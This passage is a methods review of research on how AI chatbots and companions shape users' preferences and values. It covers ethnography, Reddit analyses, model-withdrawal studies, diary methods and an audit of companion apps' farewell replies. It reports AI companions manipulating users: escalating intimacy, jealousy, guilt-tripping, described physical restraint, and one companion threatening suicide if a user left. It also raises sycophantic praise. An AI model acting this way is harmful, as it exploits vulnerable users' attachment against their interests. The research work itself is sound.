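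Some researchers use their own lives as data, a method called autoethnography. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes two months Borges spent with Liv, an AI agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude. He gave Liv a phone number and a personality based on his own messages and humour, and added it to WhatsApp and Signal chats with his friends. He later interviewed 12 people from those chats. He writes, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. An interviewer arriving months later might never have heard about such a small event.

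Borges could watch his own reactions far more closely than an outsider could. But he also built Liv, so he had reason to find it impressive, and he was testing a theory about when people start treating software as a social being. The interviews with his friends are a partial check on this possible bias, although his friends may have been generous in their answers.

The baby photo also raises a problem of consent. Borges and Gill point out that agreeing to have an AI in a group chat is different from agreeing to let it process and store everything posted there in a memory that one member controls. Fieldworkers who read group chats should probably draw the same distinction, because one person's consent to a study doesn't cover the friends who write to them.

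### Fifty-one people in three countries

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent fieldwork. Researchers from Google and the firm Gemic studied 51 people (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin) between April and July 2025. Market research firms recruited daily chatbot users, who brought in some friends and relatives. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40 of the 51.

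The main participants first recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI, showing the exchange on screen and talking it through. Researchers then visited participants at home or at work for about two hours. They photographed the surroundings, asked about daily life as well as AI, and often asked participants to show them recent chats and talk through them. In each country, four participants also did another hour-long session with a friend or family member. Finally, the team held hour-long video interviews with 12 people whose earlier answers were especially rich, and asked them to respond to its first hypotheses.

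A single visit is brief by the standards of ethnography and cannot show a routine changing, but it gave the researchers a much fuller picture of people's circumstances than a remote interview would have.

Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Some examples were mundane. Liam, in the US, photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed and fixed it. Others felt they thought more clearly, understood their emotions better or handled other people better. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions, though Koh, a parent in Singapore, felt able to test the expertise of clinicians offering support for an autistic son.

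Several described a change in who they were. Charmaine, also in Singapore, credited AI with her faster career growth and higher pay, and said her colleagues had noticed that she spoke differently and thought more broadly. Rhonda, an American business owner, felt she had gone from fulfilling 60 percent of her potential to over 80 percent. She said AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult.

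Rhonda's story is like that of P3, the interviewee who told Lee and colleagues that a companion had led her out of a religion. If the chatbot taught Rhonda what spiritual abuse looks like and she recognised it in her own life, it came closer to informing her judgement than to bypassing it. But, like P3, she may already have wanted to leave.

Rhonda also kept using the chatbot after it repeatedly said it would finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. Other participants were just as forgiving. Beacock and colleagues argue that such users mostly judge how capable they feel when using the machine, rather than the machine itself, and put up with its mistakes if they feel capable enough.

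This raises a worry about manipulation, because praise can make people feel capable. Sheilagh, a young musician, said that her AI felt "invested in my growth" and reminded her of her good qualities. She may have needed that encouragement, but a sycophantic model could produce the same feeling, and users who overlook its errors because of that feeling would have little reason to stop using it.

### Feeling capable and being capable

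Beacock and colleagues warn that some of these gains may be illusory, or may be extra confidence without new skill or material benefit. People may also do more today while losing abilities they will need later. Travis, who was delighted with how AI helped him analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Even participants who felt more powerful in their own lives generally did not feel more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself.

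The study did not measure capacity, so it does not show how often felt gains were real. Rhonda's claim to have reached 80 percent of her potential cannot be checked, but some other claims would be easy to check. Charmaine's payslips would show whether her pay rose, though not why, and a writing test without AI would show whether she had become a better communicator or only wrote better with AI's help.

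The home visits were most useful for explaining why the same products affected people differently. Participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more intimate matters and to report larger gains. Angela worked several jobs, had lost a parent, and felt estranged from friends and family. She called the chatbot her "big sister" and said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with close friends and many interests, used AI for paperwork and lesson plans.

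Participants who doubted their own judgement, or were unclear about what they valued, often deferred to the AI. Lila revised work emails over and over because she assumed ChatGPT's version must be better than hers. People like Lila may well defer on larger questions too, so they are a good group for researchers to start with when looking for value change. But the team identified these patterns while analysing data from a small sample of enthusiastic early users, so they need testing elsewhere. The direction of influence is also unclear in a case like Angela's. She may have turned to AI because her friendships had faded, or she may have let them fade further because she had AI.

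### Chatbots as part of how people look after themselves

A team at the research institute Data & Society has been studying people who use chatbots for emotional support, beginning with interviews. Vecchione (2025) reports in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* that people fitted chatbots into their existing routines of care. Some opened one during a panic attack at 2 a.m., when no friend was awake. Others used one as a journal, or because they could not afford or did not trust a therapist. One participant said that using the chatbot was like shining a flashlight on their emotions, while therapy was like turning on all the lights.

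Shame was a strong theme. Participants told chatbots things they would not tell friends or even a therapist, sometimes because they didn't want to be a burden. Vecchione concludes that chatbots are changing both how people seek help and how they define it. If people came to think that good support is private and requires nothing from anyone else, that would be close to a change in values. But many participants may have hated burdening their friends long before they tried a chatbot, in which case the chatbot only gave them a new way to act on a value they already held.

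Knowing about the risks did not determine how people behaved. Some participants understood little about how chatbots work but worried about privacy. Others understood a good deal and weren't very concerned, or were concerned but felt they could do nothing about it. A questionnaire that measured only knowledge or only concern would miss these differences.

The team later added diaries and focus groups. In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) asked people when in the day they turned to chatbots and repeatedly heard "When I'm alone." That included late nights, bouts of insomnia and the gap between a meeting and a date. Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life* describes similar routines among 20 women who use Replika to make chores more bearable, cope with illness and structure their days. Influence that builds up in such moments would be hard to detect in any single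 dramatic conversation.

Garofalo and Vecchione also acknowledge their own influence on participants. They were often the first people participants had talked to about their chatbot use. In the focus groups, participants began to compare experiences and trade advice on privacy, therapy and time offline. This was probably good for them, but it means the study was changing the behaviour it was meant to describe. The two Data & Society essays do not include the number of participants who reported each experience.

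### Nova, an assistant played by people

Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, watched attachment form from the first day, which is rarely possible with users who volunteer months into a relationship. They were designing Nova, a wellness assistant for families, and had no working version yet, so three researchers played its part. One entered the family's request into ChatGPT or Gemini, a second edited the answer, and a third adapted it to what the team knew about the family and posted it as Nova. This usually took about a minute, and the researchers told families that the prototype would be slower than other AI.

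Nine families with children aged six to ten and household incomes above $125,000 completed four weeks. Parents talked to Nova in a shared Slack channel, with an hour-long session each week and messages in between. By the end of the second week, parents were joking with Nova, calling it "he" or "she" and asking it about itself. In the fourth week, scheduling conflicts forced the team to swap the people playing Nova. Participants noticed the change in style, and some were concerned.

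None of this would have shown up in a single session. It is less clear what the families were attached to, because a person who remembered the families' earlier chats chose Nova's words. The study shows how quickly people can bond with what they believe is an AI, but a real model might have been less attentive or more flattering.

The families also came to see wellness differently. At the start, parents thought that improving one part of life required sacrificing another. Over the four weeks, the scores they gave their own wellness and their family's tended to rise together. This is a change in belief rather than in values, and the families credited reflection and human helpers as well as "the AI". They had also set goals with the researchers, filled in a scorecard every week and seen their partner's scores, which might have led couples to talk more even without the AI.

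Watching the families also showed a gap between what they asked for and what they accepted, which a survey might have missed. Eight of the nine families never asked for a human helper unprompted, yet families accepted seven of nine offers to meet one. Johnson and colleagues take this as evidence that people valued human help more than their requests suggested. But some families may have accepted because it felt awkward to say no. The team was also developing a commercial product and filed four patent applications from the work, so it had an interest in finding that families wanted what it planned to sell.

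### What members learn from a forum

Other users can also change a user's values. Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. They used software to group similar posts and had Claude label each one for features such as benefits, harms and relationship stage. They repeated the labelling with a second model, and the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, so the paper's percentages are rough.

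Members sought validation in 28.5% of the posts and offered each other support in 18.6%. They warned others about risks in only 1.9%. Many newcomers had read the forum for some time before introducing themselves, so they had already seen how members tell their stories. In a typical introduction, the writer gives the companion's name, explains that the relationship grew out of work or a creative project, and stresses that they were never looking for love.

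One forum member, who wears rings for two AI partners, was unsure why this had started: "Perhaps it was just the topic of discussion for the day." A role-played wedding followed. If that guess is right, the forum considerably influenced what this person wanted, and an interviewer who asked only about the chatbots would have attributed the forum's influence to them.

Shared stories can also make separate studies look more independent than they are. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that posts describing an unplanned relationship outnumbered those describing a deliberate search, by 10.2% to 6.5%. Similarly, none of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said they had been looking for a romantic partner. But those 13 came from communities on Discord, Reddit and TikTok, where "I wasn't looking for this" may be the respectable way to begin such a story, though it may also be true.

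Forum rules also affect what researchers can learn. Moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, so researchers cannot infer what members believe from the absence of such talk. The ban may even influence those beliefs, since members who think their AI partner is conscious rarely find anyone there who agrees or argues with them.

To show that a forum changed someone's values, researchers would need to follow members from their first posts and look for principles they adopted only after others had voiced them. Comparing members with people who use AI companions but never joined a forum would also help. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the forum changed its members or attracted people who already agreed.

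### Why posters are not typical users

Most users of AI companions never post about them. Even if a different member wrote each of the 1,506 posts, the sample would represent less than 6% of the forum's members. Reddit's interface also limited the researchers to the forum's top-ranked posts. Ranking depends heavily on other members' votes, so these were largely posts that the community liked, and posts describing harm would probably not rank highly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who acknowledge the selection bias, found that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm.

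For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and searched them for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to judge whether each remaining post was likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of parents and exams. They also used a model to extract quotations, giving priority to topics such as dependence and difficulty stopping. They kept a quotation only if it matched the original post word for word, which removed anything the model had invented or paraphrased. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they grouped into 53 topics.

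Users said AI companions comforted them and helped them explore their identity and rehearse relationships, but they also described dependence and disruption to school and social life. Many knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilt, obligation or grief. This suggests that reminding users they are talking to an AI may do little to stop a companion from manipulating them through their sense of duty.

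The study cannot show how common any of this is among teenagers, because the researchers looked specifically for problems. They also could not verify anyone's age. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts that the model attributed to teenagers were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers. Teenagers who don't mention school or their parents are presumably the easiest to miss.

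The corpus is also poorly suited to tracing change, because its 3,930 posts came from 3,523 authors, or about 1.1 posts each. A teenager may write that an AI companion changed how they see friendship, but the corpus rarely contains anything they wrote beforehand.

### What people reveal when a model disappears

People don't always know how attached they are to something until they lose it. When a company withdraws or alters a model, all its users face the change at about the same time, for reasons that have little to do with their own lives. Researchers could not ethically impose such a change on people who depend on an AI companion.

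Withdrawing a chatbot could help researchers distinguish a preference shift from a change in values. If Ana's chatbot were withdrawn and she returned to Sunday lunch within a month, her absence would probably have depended on continued access to it. If she were still staying away and refusing to help her brother a year later, a lasting change would be more likely. Recent studies of withdrawals, however, have mostly measured distress and protest.

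Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to new limits on romantic role-play. In 20 cases, the company gave no adequate notice. For the 19 events with a clear date and enough discussion, the researchers collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software estimated how many expressed anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, among other things. In simplified form, their model of the level of distress on day *t* is:

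distress = *a* + *bt* + *cx* + *J* + *st*

Here *a* is the forum's usual level, *b* is the trend before the disruption, and *x* is the same measure in unrelated control forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The last two terms apply only from the day of the disruption, when *t* is 0. *J* is the immediate jump, and *s* is any change in the trend afterwards. The control forums matter because a frightening week in the news could raise anxiety everywhere.

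Across the events, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression jumped immediately, and language about grief became more emotionally intense. Several jumps were larger when the company had removed something that supported the relationship, such as the companion itself or a form of intimacy.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction to it, so we can infer little from the average about updates that nobody minded. The people posting may also change during a crisis. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI discovered the forum through a hostile post while OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. If upset newcomers arrive during a crisis, a forum's average distress will rise even if no existing member feels worse.

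Researchers have studied the loss of GPT-4o most closely. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; some posts did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

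Lai also found that some users had turned a preference into a principle. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 16 used this language. This isn't clear evidence that a new value formed under pressure, because complaining about a forced change is already close to arguing about rights, and someone who had always cared about autonomy would write the same post. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media.

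In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the same hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only about 2% of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. The movement outlasted the first shock, but a hashtag that calls for keeping a model will attract few people who moved on easily.

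Reactions varied even among people who objected. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments, includes comments from a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English-speaking user whose main complaint was that the new model reasoned badly. Both wanted the old model back, but only the first comment is evidence of attachment.

Users' grief over GPT-4o does not show that the model manipulated them, since people also mourn friends who treated them well. It also does not establish what they lost. Many users called the newer models "cold" or "soulless", which seems to mean that the models had become less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim in a clinical assessment of successive GPT models and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users can be right that they lost something important to them but wrong about what it was.

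## Diary studies and prompts during use

People mostly post about a chatbot when something notable happens, such as a role-played wedding or the loss of a model. Forums contain little about uneventful evenings, when a chatbot would have most of its chances to influence someone like Ana. Diary studies can cover those evenings by having participants record or annotate their own experiences, either near the time or later from saved material. Researchers usually interview the participants as well.

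### Four kinds of diary

Participants can write a diary entry after each session. In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), 24 people who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly did this for two weeks. Within a few hours of each emotional support conversation, they answered 12 questions about why they had turned to the AI, what had happened and how much they trusted it. They could also upload the transcript. The study collected 92 entries and 75 transcripts.

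Participants who write an entry a few hours after a chat are unlikely to have forgotten much, but they have also had little time to reconsider it, so an entry about a soothing chat probably captures the comfort better than the quality of the advice. Keeping a diary can also affect how people use the AI. A participant who knows she will have to explain how much she trusted a reply may read it more critically. People also skip entries. Volpato and colleagues required three entries and paid slightly more for extra ones, and participants wrote just under four on average. Anyone who chatted more often than that was choosing which conversations to report, or forgetting some.

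A fixed daily log makes it harder for participants to skip uneventful days. For *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), 20 people spent a week on Social.AI, a social platform populated by AI agents. Every morning they received a link to that day's log, which covered how long they used the platform, what they did, how they felt and how it affected their day. None of them were experienced users, so their first entries are close to a baseline.

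In experience sampling, researchers send participants short questions at unpredictable moments during the day. The method dates from the arrival of pagers in the 1970s, according to *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (2019). *LonelyText* (2021), which studied loneliness among students rather than AI use, followed a typical schedule. For 14 days, students answered brief questions about their mood, thoughts and activities at three to five random times a day, and a slightly longer set before bed, for a total of 56 to 84 questionnaires.

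Recall bias is very small here because people report what they are thinking at the time. Random prompts also reach Ana at work or in the supermarket, when the chatbot isn't on her mind. But reactivity may be severe. Asking Ana about her family five times a day may influence her feelings about them more than the chatbot does. Conscientious people also tolerate the burden better than the general population does, which adds selection bias.

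Finally, participants can go back through saved chats, pick out passages and comment on them. If a participant, Ana, comments in July on chats from January, the study cannot have influenced her messages, because she didn't know then that a researcher would read them. Annotation removes most of the recall bias about what she and the chatbot wrote, but not about what it meant to her at the time.

### Sixteen AI romances

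In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) used annotation to study 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. They recruited on Reddit, rednote and Discord, and contacted some people who had posted publicly about their experiences. The participants' companions ran on products including Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and the relationships had lasted from about a month to two years.

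Researchers who combine diaries with interviews usually start with the diary. Chen and Hiniker did the interview first, so that participants could talk to the lead researcher for an hour before deciding whether to share their chats. This seems to have worked, since 13 of the 16 participants shared chat material, 12 by filling in the diary and one by providing a full chat history instead.

Each participant got an online whiteboard with 13 prompts about key moments, such as how the relationship began, a tense conversation or a chat at bedtime. Each prompt had space for screenshots and an unfinished sentence to complete. Participants had a week to fill in the whiteboard and could skip prompts or reword the sentences. Chen and Hiniker decided against daily entries because the important moments could have happened at any point in the relationship.

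When the interview comes before the screenshots, the interviewer cannot ask about them, and people who have just spent an hour describing the relationship may look for chats that match what they said. A short second interview would help with both problems.

Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups:

- **Manufacturing intimacy.** Companions escalated the relationship, agreed with the user and blurred fiction with real life. One woman's romance began after her AI finished an essay by thanking its "human partner". Another woman sent a photo from a trip, and her companion recommended a restaurant where it claimed to have eaten with colleagues.
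- **Fostering co-dependency.** Companions asked for reassurance, promised always to be there and kept the conversation going. When one man wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand what it meant to her.
- **Violating boundaries.** Companions were jealous, kept returning to sex after users had objected, or started arguments. One woman's companion would block her during fights, and winning it back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay.

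PID8, a 21-year-old woman, had a companion on Character.AI that told her not to wear a dress to a party because she would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves. Many of the examples would also count as manipulation; a suicide threat, for instance, gives the user no good reason to stay.

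The paper's broader conclusion, that companies design AI companions to retain users, goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Another user had created PID8's companion, basing it on a possessive, mentally ill character from a book PID8 did not know. The threat may have come from that persona rather than from a strategy for retaining customers, although the company still allowed it. Not every companion pushed for romance, either. A woman using DeepSeek said that hers turned her down for several days and told her to love someone in the real world before it gave in.

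### What screenshots can support

If a participant says in an interview that their AI companion got jealous, the account mixes what the companion wrote with how the participant took it. A screenshot records what the companion wrote, so researchers can make claims about its behavior without relying on the participant's description.

This applies only to words that appear in a screenshot, and Chen and Hiniker rarely say which quotations do. They present the suicide threat as PID8's recollection, without saying whether any of the chats she shared contain it. She seems unlikely to have misremembered such a threat, but its wording and the messages leading up to it are less certain. Several other striking examples come from two participants who did not take part in the diary.

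Letting participants choose the screenshots also makes it impossible to tell how common a behaviour is. Suppose two companions each send 10,000 messages in a year, and five of the first companion's messages sound jealous, compared with 500 of the second's. If a researcher asks for a tense conversation, both users might share three similar screenshots. Gradual influence is also easy to miss. Ana's chatbot could make forty mild remarks about her mother, none memorable enough to share. Participants may also leave out embarrassing messages, including ones that would show they started the argument. Collecting whole chat histories avoids much of this but exposes far more of a person's private life.

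### An audit of goodbyes

Researchers can check some of these findings by testing the apps directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

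In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye. About 13% of the manipulative replies, or 5% of all replies from the five apps, described physical or coercive restraint, such as grabbing the user by the arm.

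The audit avoids two weaknesses of the diaries. No participant picked out the worst replies, and the conversations started from scratch, so no user had spent months turning the companion into a needy partner. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants used Replika or Character.AI, which makes their reports more believable.

But logging off for the night is different from ending a relationship, and the audit has no category for threats of self-harm. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although GPT-4o played the user. In three sets of real conversations the researchers examined, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye, though longer conversations were more likely to have one.

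De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. People sent an average of 3.6 more messages after the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but guilt did not.

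That last result may not hold for long relationships. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little after a brief chat, but several of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt obliged to look after companions they had known for months. Diary studies can pick up a sense of duty that takes longer to develop than a 15-minute experiment allows.

### What participants came to want from people

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker report how the same 16 people thought their relationships had affected them. Some changes sound healthy. One woman, whose human ex-boyfriend had never listened to her, realised through her companion that she wanted a partner who did. Others are more worrying. One man found himself wishing that a future partner would be "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic. Four of the 16 wondered whether their companion could somehow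 reach beyond the computer, in this life or after death, or firmly believed that it could.

Another woman said she could probably now accept a marriage arranged by her family, even one without love. Her preferences have changed a lot, but she doesn't seem to value love any less. She feels that she has already had an ideal relationship with her AI, so she no longer needs a husband to provide one. The man who wants obedience may be closer to a change in values, because his wish could reflect a different idea of how partners should treat each other. It would help to know whether he has also become less patient with friends who disagree with him.

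The diary prompts may have encouraged some stories of change. One sentence participants could complete began, "I realized the relationship had changed because I felt". They could skip or rewrite it, and it was about the relationship rather than their values, but it was easier to complete for someone who had noticed a change. Chen and Hiniker say they report perceived impacts rather than causal effects, and they recommend studies that follow people over time.

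### Asking again after the consequences

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that collects a user's judgement of a chatbot's answer twice. A language model sorts each conversation by topic. If the conversation fits one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel, shopping or relationships, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer on qualities including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.

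BITE then looks for a related email in the user's Gmail, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip. When it finds one, it shows the user the old exchange and asks whether the answer influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share relevant browsing history from between the chat and the email.

To count as related, the email must be on the same topic and share enough words with the chat. The measure is Jaccard similarity:

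words in both texts ÷ words in either text

Each distinct word counts once, and the similarity must exceed 0.5. If a chat contains 300 distinct words and an email contains 100, the similarity cannot exceed 0.33, even if every word in the email also appears in the chat. BITE will therefore miss many consequences, and it cannot detect any that happen offline, such as a phone call from Ana's mother, who feels hurt.

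Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, most of them about homework, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, about 44 hours later on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force.

A pair of ratings measures a preference shift much better than a single rating, because a shift is a difference between two points in time. Suppose Ana's chatbot advises her on Saturday to skip lunch, and she rates the advice five out of five. On Tuesday she hears that her mother had cooked her favourite meal for that lunch, and she rates the same advice two. A researcher with only the Saturday rating would see a satisfied user. With both ratings, the researcher can see that Ana stopped endorsing the advice once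 she knew its consequences.

Even so, her lower rating is not evidence that her values changed. She may regret the advice because she cares about her family as much as ever. BITE measures how people reassess answers, so a study of values would also need to ask Ana about her family both times.

The evidence for a fall in trust is also tentative. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). A standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. Answers that start with the top rating can only go down, and hindsight may make a bad answer look more obviously bad than it did at the time. The study may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

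### Six weeks with Ernie Bot

Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, followed people for longer, recruiting 16 adults in China with mild to moderate emotional distress. After an interview and questionnaires, participants talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot about whatever was on their minds, twice a week for four weeks, for 15 to 30 minutes at a time. They also kept a diary in which they rated their mood and noted any new insights. They spent the fifth week without the chatbot and had a final interview in the sixth.

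Participants began to talk more like the chatbot, Ernie Bot. The overlap between their words and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth, and they referred to its earlier statements more often. Their average score on a scale of how people make sense of difficult events rose from 23.8 to 28.4. By the fourth week, a quarter of them said that Ernie Bot had given them a new way to describe a problem, for example by treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive.

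It is hard to tell how much of this was a change in people's views. They may have picked up Ernie Bot's vocabulary without adopting the views it expressed, just as Ana might start talking about "boundaries". Fan and Liu also mention that the chatbot mirrored users' language, which could raise the overlap even if no user changed.

The diary may have had effects of its own. One participant wrote that typing out their worries every week had forced them to organise their thoughts, and writing on a blank page might have done the same. The form also asked about insights and shifts "triggered by the interaction", wording that suggests the interaction caused them. Participants filled it in after each session, so even the "before" mood rating relied on memory. Without a control group, the study cannot separate Ernie Bot's influence from that of writing, attention from researchers or the passage of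 time.

The week without sessions was a good idea, since it could have shown whether the changes lasted. But according to the methods section, participants repeated the scale in the sixth week, while the results section dates the higher score to the fourth. If the fourth week is right, the score shows only that people had changed while they were still using Ernie Bot.

### A diary that could detect a change in values

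A better study would recruit people who are about to start using a chatbot regularly, and might follow this schedule:

| Period | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Month before use | Answer questions about values twice, two weeks apart |
| 24 weeks of use | Repeat the value questions every six weeks; each week, write one entry after a randomly chosen session and answer two prompts at random times |
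| Four-week pause | Stop using the chatbot, if they are willing, and write nothing |
| End of the pause, and six months later | Answer the value questions again and go through saved chats in an interview |

The value questions should involve concrete conflicts in several parts of life. For Ana, one might be about giving up a free weekend to help her brother move, and another about a colleague who wants time off to look after a parent. The situations should be new each time so that she can't repeat her last answer. Asking her twice before she starts shows how much her answers vary anyway.

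Weekly entries and prompts would total 72 over the 24 weeks, about as many as the students in the loneliness study faced in two weeks. They have to be spaced far apart because values change slowly and people get tired. A quarter of those who started Volpato and colleagues' two-week study did not finish. If a study lost a quarter of its participants every two weeks, only about 3% would remain after 24 weeks. Losses would probably slow once the least committed had left, but a demanding diary could still leave very few participants.

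The wording of diary prompts should not single out the chatbot. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a study of how people look for information, used the same diary template for ChatGPT and Google, changing only the name of the tool. The template asked what was unsatisfying as well as what was useful. Ana's diary could ask, "Did anything you read or heard this week affect a decision? If so, what?" She could mention the chatbot, her brother or a podcast, or say that nothing had.

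To measure reactivity, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to answer only the value questions. If the values of the people keeping diaries changed more, the diary was probably part of the reason. Testing whether the chatbot caused the rest of the change would require a trial with a control group.

The pause needs to last longer than a week, because answers from the first few days might reflect loss more than values. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's participants had broken up with their AI companions. Five went back, and one compared being without hers to coming off drugs. Nobody should have to stop, and natural breaks can provide similar evidence. For example, one man in the study drifted away from his companion once his exams were over.

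Ana's values probably changed if she gave family lower priority in several unrelated situations, the drop was larger than the variation in her answers at the start, and it persisted after the pause.

### Caring for people who share intimate chats

Researchers who read diary entries as they arrive may learn that someone is in trouble while there is still time to help. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had stopped taking anxiety medication and ended therapy, and said his companion had made both unnecessary. A researcher reading a live diary might learn of a decision like that on the day it was made. The study plan should specify who reads the entries, how soon, and what they do if they are worried.

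Some teams exclude people at higher risk. Fan and Liu screened out anyone with severe depression or suicidal thoughts and referred them to professionals, while Volpato and colleagues excluded people taking mental health medication. These rules protect participants, but they leave out some of the people a chatbot might influence most.

Looking back through old chats can be upsetting too. For Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman logged back in to a companion app she had left years earlier, and the companion told her it had missed her. She had struggled with its farewell when she first left, and the study exposed her to the same kind of appeal again. Where an app allows it, researchers should let participants download old chats without reopening the conversation.

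Participants also need control over what others see. Chen and Hiniker asked participants to blur identifying details, removed the names of companions as well as users, and did not quote sexually explicit material. They also limited how much distressing material the researchers read in one sitting. Volpato and colleagues gave participants ten days to check their anonymised data and ask for removals. Other people mentioned in the chats have no such control. Ana can agree to share a conversation about her mother's health or her brother's debts, but her mother and brother have not agreed, so researchers should remove details that identify them even if Ana doesn't mind.

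## Dyadic interviews and second accounts of the same relationship

Ana's mother and brother never agreed to appear in her chats, but they may have noticed things that Ana has not. Her brother might remember that she was short with him on the phone in March, months before she would have said that anything had changed. In a dyadic interview, researchers interview both members of a pair, together or apart, and analyse them as a pair. Unlike an interview with the user alone, this gives researchers a second account of the same months from someone else who was there.

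### Together or apart

Researchers have used dyadic interviews mostly with people who share an experience, such as spouses, or patients and the relatives who care for them. *The Practice of Dyadic Interviewing* (Szulc and King, 2022) describes the usual format, in which the two people sit together and respond to each other as well as to the interviewer. Some researchers interview the two separately and combine the accounts only in the analysis, especially when one has power over the other, as a supervisor has over a doctoral student.

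Szulc interviewed 47 pairs of colleagues about altruism at work. A support worker called Andy doubted that his helpfulness was altruistic, because he got so much out of it. His colleague Gail reminded him how much research he had done to help a man called Ian, with no benefit to his career. Andy softened his position a little, though he never accepted the label. An interviewer who had just met Andy could not have raised that example. Similarly, if Ana said that she had always put her independence first, her brother might remind her of a job she turned down to stay near their mother.

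But being interviewed together can also keep people from saying what they would say alone. Campbell (2021) warns of this in *The Invisible Influences Behind Joint Interviews*, which draws on interviews with 18 couples about their use of technology. Ana is unlikely to tell an interviewer that her mother bores her if her mother is sitting there, and a married man may not want his wife to hear what he tells an AI companion. One person may also do most of the talking. In one of Szulc's interviews, a support worker gave short answers while her colleague talked at length, until the interviewer turned to her and asked what she thought.

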